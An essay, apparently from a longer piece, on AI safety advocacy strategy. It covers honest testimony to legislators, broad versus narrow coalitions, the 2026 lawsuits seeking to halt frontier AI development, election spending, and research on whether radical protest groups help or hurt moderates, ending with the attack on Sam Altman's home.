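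The usual explanation is that people feel they should return a concession, which would explain why the technique stopped working when a different person made the second request. An advocate who sincerely wants a ban makes no such concession by supporting a transparency bill, since she will ask for the ban again next year. If she demands a ban she doesn't want as an opening bid, she is misleading people. Legislators also differ from students on a campus path. They have staff, expect lobbyists to ask for too much, and will hear from opponents who use the larger request to argue against the smaller one.

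SB 1047 and SB 53 look a little like an example of door-in-the-face, since Wiener asked for a lot, was refused, and came back with a smaller request. But the bills came a year apart, and Newsom's own experts had recommended the outline of the second. The technique is too weak a reason to demand a ban, but there is also little evidence that sincerely demanding one would make a smaller request less likely to succeed.

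### A witness at a hearing

In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's Sam Altman, testifying under oath, that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then brought up jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Someone worried about fraud could have given the same answer. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post, who recounts the exchange, calls Altman's answer a lie of omission. If Altman had changed his mind since his earlier statement, he could have said so.

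Suppose a state senator holds a hearing on a bill that would make AI companies publish their safety plans. A witness wants a ban on superintelligence, and the senator asks her whether the bill would keep the public safe.

She would mislead him if she said, "Yes. This is a balanced bill that manages the risks and lets companies keep innovating." He asked about safety, and he will vote believing that someone who has studied the worst cases is satisfied, though she might tell herself that managing a risk isn't the same as removing it.

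She could instead say: "It would help, and I hope you pass it. Outsiders could check what the companies promise, and somebody might catch a dangerous fault in time. But it would not keep the public safe, because a company could publish its plan and then build something nobody can control. I think the law should forbid that. Please don't tell voters that this bill solves the problem." She tells the senator how she wants him to vote before she mentions the ban, and she doesn't make her support for one depend on the other.

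A witness who is less sure should say so: "I support the bill. I think there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, though some serious people put it much higher and others much lower. I would rather nobody built it yet, but some ways of stopping it could do harm, and I don't know which way is best. These reports would help you decide." A legislator would find less to quote in this than in a flat demand for a ban, but he would have a better idea of how much weight to give her opinion.

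Neither witness has to bring up extinction every time she speaks. If the senator asks only whether 15 days is too long to report an accident, she can say that three would be better without mentioning the ban, because leaving it out won't mislead him about the deadline. She can put her wider view in her written statement, where he can read it before the vote. If he then asks whether the bill goes far enough, she has to tell him what she thinks.

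## Whom to form coalitions with

A senator can easily ignore a witness who wants superintelligence banned if nobody else in his state is asking for anything similar. AI safety advocates can seek allies in a narrow coalition or a broad one. The narrow coalition consists of officials, security experts and the more safety-minded AI companies, most of whom already understand the technical argument. The broad one could include unions, parents, artists, people fighting data centres, religious groups, and populists of the left and right. It would have far more voters, but most of them are angry about issues other than human extinction.

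Advocates tried the narrow coalition first and got results. As Transformer recounts, Britain's AI Security Institute hired testers from leading companies, other countries set up similar institutes, and advocates inside regulatory bodies got transparency and adversarial testing into the EU's AI Act. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. When officials grant something without public attention, they can later withdraw it because few voters will notice.

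### What the partners want

Someone could satisfy most of these partners without making a catastrophe less likely.

| Partner | Main demand | What might satisfy it while the danger remained |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Rules they can administer, and a national lead in AI | Tests and reports that leave development going |
| Security experts | Models that nobody can steal or use for attacks | A well-guarded company that keeps building more capable models |
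| Safety-minded companies | Rules that bind their rivals too | Standards they already meet |
| Unions | Jobs, pay and a say over automation | Contracts that protect current members |
| Parents | Chatbots that don't harm their children | Age limits and safer products |
| Artists and writers | Consent and payment | A licence fee |
| Opponents of data centres | Clean water, quiet and affordable electricity | A different site |
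| Religious groups | Protection of human dignity, work and family | Limits on uses such as artificial companions |
| Left-wing populists | Public control and a share of the profits | A publicly owned race to superintelligence |
| Right-wing populists | Curbs on Big Tech, and protection for families and workers | A race run by companies they trust more |

Writers sued OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 because, they said, their books support huge businesses without compensation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases in which users or their families say ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by endorsing suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could pay every writer and fix every chatbot, and still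 train a dangerous model that never leaves its own data centre. The suits may slow OpenAI down a little by making AI more expensive to build.

The table simplifies people's views, since one person can have several worries about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed in October 2026, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. Pope Leo XIV has spoken of AI as a challenge to both human dignity and labour. Someone who joins a coalition because of one worry may come to share another.

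Companies are probably the most useful partners in the narrow coalition, and also the hardest to trust. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared AI companies to oil companies in a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, which Transformer quotes. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. Companies that cooperate may also face legal trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If the lawsuit succeeds, companies may first need a law that allows them to arrange a pause among themselves, which is Scott Alexander's second choice.

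### What the public says, and what it does

The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, shortly after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace of AI development in the United States was too fast and 8% thought it too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it too fast.

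About eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, but about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. This is encouraging for advocates, though few people would say that human control was unimportant.

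Other polls that month gave different figures. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points fewer than in the AP-NORC sample of all adults. The progressive news site Common Dreams published two results that were more striking. The figure in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is close to AP-NORC's but concerns a much more extreme claim. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, thirteen days before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, so respondents can only have judged a description of it. They also had not yet seen the advertisements that opponents would run against a bill with a chance of passing.

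AI still seems to rank low when people vote. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll for the November midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). If each voter named one issue, only about three in ten chose immigration, health care, AI or anything else. Some of those who chose the economy may have been thinking about AI and their jobs, but a legislator couldn't tell that from the results.

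Fewer still are willing to protest. 64% of American adults is roughly 170 million people, while Transformer estimated that the protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Holly Elmore has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A politician can conclude from the polls that regulating AI is fairly safe politically, but not that voters would reward her for it.

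She also has no strong reason to leave the issue to the other party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### The case for breadth

Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will pass AI legislation whether or not safety advocates take part, and that the organised groups that show up will shape it. In Transformer's April 2026 essay, he says AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He describes job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of one disease, a group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. He thinks people who fear extinction are describing the same disease from another angle.

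The essay also argues that the people who will fight hardest are those already suffering, such as graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs. In the same poll, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. These figures suggest that extinction is barely on the public's agenda now, which weakens the objection that other causes in a broad coalition would push it off.

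In a 2026 forum post, an activist cited the veto of SB 1047 to argue that advocates gain little by staying moderate, since the companies fought even that bill. The activist said advocates should instead build a movement at town halls, in unions and in churches, and suggested pairing safety researchers with experienced organisers from other causes. The movement would unite people around concern about the concentration of wealth and power, and its aims would include public oversight of AI development and a treaty with China.

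The argument from SB 1047 looks weaker now that OpenAI has supported stronger state laws. The practical advice is better. The post's example is a new coalition in Pittsburgh that has recruited two unions of about 1,000 members each. Its other members include a university effective altruism group and a student Democratic club. If organisers begin with the people they already know, the coalition will probably lean left.

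The activist also warned that safety people sound condescending when they correct the public about data centres, and that this does them more harm than good. The post still recommends correcting misconceptions, but in a way that takes people's wider complaints about the companies seriously. That is harder when allies disagree about the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two camps struggle to agree about water use. An advocate who thinks her allies exaggerate it doesn't have to say so at every rally, but if a senator asks her whether data centres are draining the local reservoir, she should tell him what she believes.

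Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement could hold very different groups together because they all wanted to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and people who fear superintelligence share no such aim. She suggests that they meet regularly and look for one.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that advocates would lose control of any mass movement they built. The technical case for AI risk has not caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people through concerns about jobs or the environment, or through dislike of tech companies. Those members would want simple demands, but useful safety policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level or a fixed threshold of computing power would already be out of date.

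Most movements can also see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories may make things worse. If public pressure stops a company from releasing a model, for example, the company may keep using it internally. Leicht expects that, without a way to measure progress, the movement will turn to its members' other grievances, and politicians will satisfy them with AI rules that do nothing about catastrophe.

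He also worries that organisers could undermine existing support. Senators took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws seriously because it looked spontaneous, and officials in the Trump administration were already watching who funded safety groups. He fears, too, that the public would blame respectable organisations for whatever the wildest protesters did.

Leicht prefers separate groups that each speak for one constituency. He praises Encode, which combined its youth advocacy with work on laws against child abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Many of the same people would take part, but nobody would have to persuade a union to see itself as an AI safety organisation.

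His argument is stronger against a movement for "AI safety" in general than against one for a halt. He notes that the Leave campaign united very different opponents of the European Union behind one policy, and says AI safety has no goal of that size. But a ban on superintelligence is such a goal, and it would stay relevant longer than a pause at GPT-4 because it doesn't depend on any particular model. Campaigners would still have to agree on a definition of superintelligence and on what to do after winning. The Leave campaign never settled what to do after winning, and Parliament spent years arguing about it.

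### Ngo's worry about culture

Richard Ngo raised a different problem in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He described two futures for the AI safety community and admitted that both were caricatures. In the first, the community becomes the place where the best young researchers go to understand the newest models. When the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to join regulatory agencies and make the rules work.

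In the second, the community comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away experts, and its members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT. Some oppose useful alignment research because companies might benefit from it, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The movement cares more about making a statement than about details, so the laws it gets are full of loopholes. Machine learning researchers who turn up in AI safety circles are told they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had already happened to a friend.

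He didn't ask anyone to stop advocating a pause, only to think about how their advocacy would affect the community. Some readers were unconvinced:

- One retold both stories with the opposite endings. The researchers could make steady progress that comes too late, or even speed up the race by attracting talent. The activists could win national laws and huge investment, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo replied that money does much less for alignment research, where progress is harder to measure.
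- Another said that people can agree with activists when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, so nobody has to choose between the two cultures.
- A third defended the boycott of ChatGPT. Ngo thought that safety researchers who refuse to use the best AI are like hackers who refuse to use computers. The reader accepted this for researchers but not for everyone else, and said that climate activists who give up flying are harder to accuse of hypocrisy.

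The second reply is true of individuals, but people absorb more from those around them than it implies. Leicht's separate organisations offer some protection, since a union can campaign loudly without setting the mood of a research group. Ngo also criticises the insiders. Transformer reports that in the 2024 survey of AI safety experts, he said the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, because outsiders find it hard to distinguish these from a bid for power.

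### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that a broad coalition of four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint.

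It relies on a Californian law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- work towards AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability
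- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developers might lose control of

This list is evidence against Leicht's prediction. Public Citizen also campaigns on drug prices, campaign finance and the climate, and Heat Initiative exists to protect children online. Yet none of the five practices concerns jobs, copyright, electricity bills or harm to children. The partners set their other causes aside, at least in this document, and catastrophic risk displaced those causes rather than being displaced by them. In return, the partners got a prominent case against companies they were already fighting, filed nine days after an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. The press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions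 bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline rather than extinction, a small concession by the people most worried about superintelligence.

They made a larger one by going to a state court, which can bind these five companies but not their Chinese rivals. A victory would be closer to a unilateral US stop than to a global pause. The remedy is also blunt, as Leicht would expect. A judge who thought some of the complaint justified might still hesitate to bar five companies from developing any new model.

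In September Florida had made a narrower request, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The filing may not have been the reason, since OpenAI had also stopped some work on Astra because of its hacking abilities. But Florida's attorney general is a Republican, and his request resembles what safety advocates have asked for since 2023. By mid-November no court had ruled on either request.

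### Election money

In August 2025 a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It promised to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the rest. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer.

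The super PAC Leading the Future named Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target, even though his bill was moderate and would not have imposed a halt. Such spending can influence other legislators even when it doesn't defeat anyone, because they see who was attacked.

Supporters of AI safeguards also took money from an AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. That was a seventh of what Leading the Future claimed, though Public First Action was also raising money elsewhere. It supported candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards, and one of its first campaigns backed Senator Marsha Blackburn's run for governor of Tennessee.

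Supporters of limited measures gained a way to defend politicians who take a risk for them. But they also made it easier for opponents to claim that AI regulation is one company's plan to beat its competitors. Anthropic gained allies in both parties without committing to anything stricter than the rules it already favoured.

Campaigners for a halt to AI development gained much less. The candidates Anthropic supported may help them by resisting a federal law that overrides state ones. But Dario Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and a politician who hopes for Anthropic's support next time has a reason not to propose one. A union would also attach conditions to its money, but a halt would not put the union out of business.

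### Left and right together

The most successful alliance so far defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Leicht credits the populist right, particularly Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, with carrying public opposition into the Senate. Blackburn had first negotiated the five-year compromise with Ted Cruz. She then dropped it, saying it could let tech companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives.

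Safety advocates accepted that her reasons didn't include extinction, and the states kept the power they later used to pass safety laws. The Republicans who joined broke somewhat with their party's leaders and kept their own states' laws. Nobody had to agree on what good AI regulation would look like, because everyone was voting against the same clause. The senators who tried to write a safety law together in 2026 had a much harder task, and their talks stalled.

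Campaigners for a halt need Republicans because, as one reader replied to Transformer's essay, a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration. The reader suggested appealing to conservatives' dislike of permanent dependence on state handouts. The forum post *The current AI strategic landscape* also warns that advocates are in great trouble if AI becomes a fight between left and right, but its author has no interest in pretending to be conservative. That limit is sensible, since advocates can recruit conservatives who have their own reasons to fear AI and let them make the case.

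Another post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, calls ideological discomfort essential to a broad coalition. It cites Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. Navalny's own nationalist statements later led Amnesty International to withdraw his status as a prisoner of conscience for some months, so such associations can lose a cause allies when it most needs them. Siding with such people on a vote is safer than sharing a platform with them, and nobody in the moratorium fight had to endorse Bannon's other opinions.

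A global pause would require more of such allies than the moratorium did. Bannon and Susan Rice, who served under Obama and Biden, both signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither had to say whether Chinese inspectors should be allowed into American data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want the government to compete with countries like China. Advocates who hope to keep the populist right's support for a treaty should ask them about inspections early, while there is still time to design checks they could accept.

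## Whether a radical wing helps or harms moderates

The AI safety movement doesn't have to decide as a whole whether to demand a halt, though advocates who argue about it often write as if it did. PauseAI can march for a global pause while a policy organisation asks a state senator for a law on incident reports. People can then argue for what they believe, without pretending that safety plans would satisfy them when they want a ban, or calling for a ban they think would be a mistake. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement benefits from this kind of variety. She told Transformer that some of its groups try to change how the whole public thinks, while others run local campaigns, become activist shareholders in energy companies or help to elect green candidates.

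This division of labour is a third position in the dispute, and probably the most comfortable one, because nobody has to give anything up. But it depends on the factual claim that the groups don't damage each other. Leicht, who warned against building a mass movement, doubts this. The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for any change, good or bad, that radical groups cause in support for moderate ones.

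### How radicals could help or hurt

Radicals could make moderates look reasonable. A lobbyist who asks for outside audits may seem less extreme to a legislator who has just met people who want to shut down every large training run. A company could also find it riskier to refuse her if it expects angrier people with larger demands to come next. Radicals can also draw attention to an issue. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, was unpopular, and said itself that it had failed, but the Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then won changes in policy.

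A radical wing can harm moderates if the public blames the whole cause for what a few people do, and opponents have an incentive to encourage this. Moderates then spend their time explaining who their members are instead of working on legislation. Governments may also respond to disruption with laws that restrict everyone's protests.

The moderate and radical roles also have to be genuine. If a lobbyist and a protest group secretly agreed that the group would frighten a senator and the lobbyist would offer him a way out, he would be right to stop trusting both. Sometimes the two sides want incompatible things. If the lobbyist accepts a federal law that overrides state rules on AI development for three years, campaigners for a halt lose their chance in the states as well, so they have to oppose her.

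### Donors and voters in the 1960s

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he followed donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He counted income from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a critical review of the book Haines later wrote. Haines concluded that white donors gave more to moderate organisations, such as the NAACP, as other groups became more radical, contrary to the common belief that black radicals had frightened off white supporters.

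Haines's result is suggestive, but a rise in donations during a turbulent decade doesn't establish what the radicals contributed to it. Donations may have grown for other reasons, such as anger at police violence. Cause and effect could also be reversed. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning attention and support.

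Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied how black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected voters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Violence by protesters, however, moved news coverage and public concern towards "social control". To separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets whatever their politics. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 shifted 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, and that this probably decided the presidential election.

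Both results could be true, because the donors and the voters were different people. After a riot, a foundation might give the NAACP more money while a suburban voter chose Richard Nixon, so moderates could gain income but lose the government they needed. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the findings directly today, since racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest.

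### Separating tactics from aims

A group can be radical in what it wants or in how it behaves. Real groups are often radical in both ways, so historians have trouble telling which matters. Simpson and colleagues separated the two in two online experiments with Americans, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656.

Each participant first read about one invented group. The researchers varied the group's aims and tactics independently. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. Average support for the moderate group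 was as follows.

| First group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than one who had read about peaceful tactics about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. Radical aims had no significant effect on support in either experiment.

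In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. Radical aims reduced support for the group that held them by 1.93 points and brought the moderates no reliable benefit.

The design favoured the moderates in some ways. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see, and no hostile politician told them the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues say that a longer gap between the two readings, or a successful attempt to link the groups, could weaken or even reverse the effect. But the moderates in the study never publicly disowned the radicals, and doing so might have strengthened the effect.

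In an earlier and larger series of studies, two of the same researchers had found that extreme protest reduced people's support for the movements behind it. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,399 people in all, according to Psyciencia. The experiments tested protests that harmed others or caused serious disruption, such as blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In five of the six, people who disliked the protest also supported the cause itself less.

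That last result is more worrying for a lobbyist, because she needs votes for the policy more than she needs people to like her organisation. Simpson and colleagues found no such damage when they asked about climate policy and eating less meat.

### Just Stop Oil

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, and for their study, published in 2024, the polling company YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Social Change Lab reported at the time that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

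The study examined a real campaign and used a representative sample, but it had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time. Judging by the reported numbers, Just Stop Oil also probably caused only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total increase of 0.06. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies; if anything, the association was slightly negative, though this could easily have been chance.

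*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines the group's whole three-year campaign. Only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably. It got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but only 17 of 250 people surveyed could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal projects. Others thought it wanted people to stop using fossil fuels immediately, as its name suggests.

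The Conservative government tried to use the group's unpopularity against Labour. Its energy secretary called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new licences. Conservative voters turned against a ban on new licences in 2023, but Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security are a more likely cause than the protests. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about where it started, and a Labour government was keeping its promise to ban new licences. The attempt to link moderates with radicals doesn't seem to have changed the policy.

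The government cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws, which would also apply to marchers who had never blocked a road. In one survey, only 29% of people supported prison for non-violent but disruptive protest in general, but in a later one, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences given to Just Stop Oil's activists.

### Later tests

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, the largest replication, reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French people saw a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Extreme tactics reduced support for the group using them, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the tactics, the larger the reductions. They did not benefit a moderate group. The experiment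 was preregistered and nearly five times the size of the American climate study, which is a reason not to treat the 0.14 figure as settled.

Other experiments suggest that anger at a radical group mostly doesn't spread to the rest of its movement. Nylund and colleagues tested descriptions of peaceful and extreme climate protests on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults and found no loss of support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Joly and colleagues likewise found that people disliked mass obstruction but didn't significantly change their views of the activists' goals. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments for *The Radical Flank*. The presence of radicals increased support for moderates among 485 people in Britain, but among 455 people in the United States its only effect was to reduce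 support for the radicals.

The effect may also depend on the audience and the time period. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. The study used a language model to rate 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. Over 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with more favourable articles about Fridays for Future and more favourable comments on left-leaning sites, but less favourable comments on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and comments on left-leaning sites became slightly less favourable than they would otherwise have been.

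Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Democrats and Republicans. But if real politics is closer to the German pattern, radical protest would do the most harm among conservatives, whose votes a global pause would need.

### A radical aim with moderate tactics

PauseAI has radical aims, but it protests legally and forbids its members to break the law. In the experiments, groups that combined radical aims with moderate tactics had little effect on other groups. A lobbyist therefore shouldn't expect PauseAI's marches to make her look more reasonable to voters, but these results don't show that she must keep her distance from the group.

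A halt may not even seem radical to voters. The invented groups in the experiments wanted to end all use of animals for food, or all use of fossil fuels within a year, and participants thought these aims extreme. But in polls, majorities of Americans favour prohibiting superintelligence until developers can build it safely. If most people already support the demand, it can't make an audit law look mild by comparison. A senator or a chief executive might still find the demand extreme, but the participants in the experiments were ordinary members of the public.

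They also provide little evidence about whether radicals make moderates harder to refuse, because survey respondents have nothing to bargain with. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced their ban while other senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI companies. The ban may have made the duty of care easier to accept, but the Hugging Face hack had already alarmed Congress, and the talks stalled anyway.

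None of these experiments concerned AI. The forum study *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* argues by analogy with the European campaign against genetically modified crops. It concludes that small AI protests can work, since they have received far more press coverage than their size would suggest. But heavy press coverage did not help Just Stop Oil explain what it wanted. The study also concludes that the movement's main handicap was a lack of political allies, which Sanders and Casar have since reduced. It notes that opinion on modified crops moved quickly after sudden, dramatic events, which is close to what PauseAI hopes for.

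The Social Change Lab warned that moderates may benefit from a radical wing only if the movement is large and people can easily tell its groups apart. The AI safety movement is small, and two of its best-known protest groups are called PauseAI and Stop AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, had to introduce them to Fortune readers as separate organisations with similar names.

### Stop AI

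The activist group Stop AI uses civil disobedience to campaign against superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at an event and handed Sam Altman a subpoena to testify at their trial. Later that month, OpenAI locked down its offices because of an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. A group can condemn violence without being able to control what every member does.

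The experiments suggest that blockades will make Stop AI less popular. A policy organisation might gain a little from them, if people notice that it is a different organisation and if the American result holds rather than the French one. Stop AI could reply that it wants to put pressure on a company, not to be liked, and that surveys of the public don't measure that pressure. This is fair, but a few people blocking a doorway put little economic pressure on a company as rich as OpenAI.

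Hunger strikes are more radical than marches but less radical than blockades. In 2025 a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India stopped eating to protest the race to superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be annoying. A hunger strike harms only the striker and disrupts almost nothing, so it doesn't meet Feinberg and colleagues' definition of extreme protest. It might win attention without the usual backlash, but their results don't cover hunger strikes.

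### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone to threaten to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, arson, criminal threats and possession of an incendiary device, according to The Next Web. Since January he had written online about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

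He had also joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and described his connection with the group. He had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and given him a warning. He had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

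Other groups quickly condemned the attack. Stop AI said that the suspect had never been a member, and the head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. Some commentators still called the suspect a PauseAI activist, and a headline that The AI Daily Brief quotes accused "AI doomers" of building a radical ideology that their followers were now acting on. The experiments did not include this kind of guilt by association.

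Some people outside the field cheered. Transformer quotes Instagram users who asked where they could contribute to a bail fund. Anger at AI's backers also extended beyond people who feared extinction. That month someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026).

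Comments on Instagram are a poor measure of opinion. Five months after the attack, most Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Without a comparable poll from just before the attack, the result can't show how opinion changed, but it rules out a collapse in public concern. The attack doesn't seem to have scared legislators off limited measures either, since the governor of Illinois signed his state's AI safety law less than three months afterwards. A single attack that injured nobody may be too small to change opinion much, and a death could have a very different effect.

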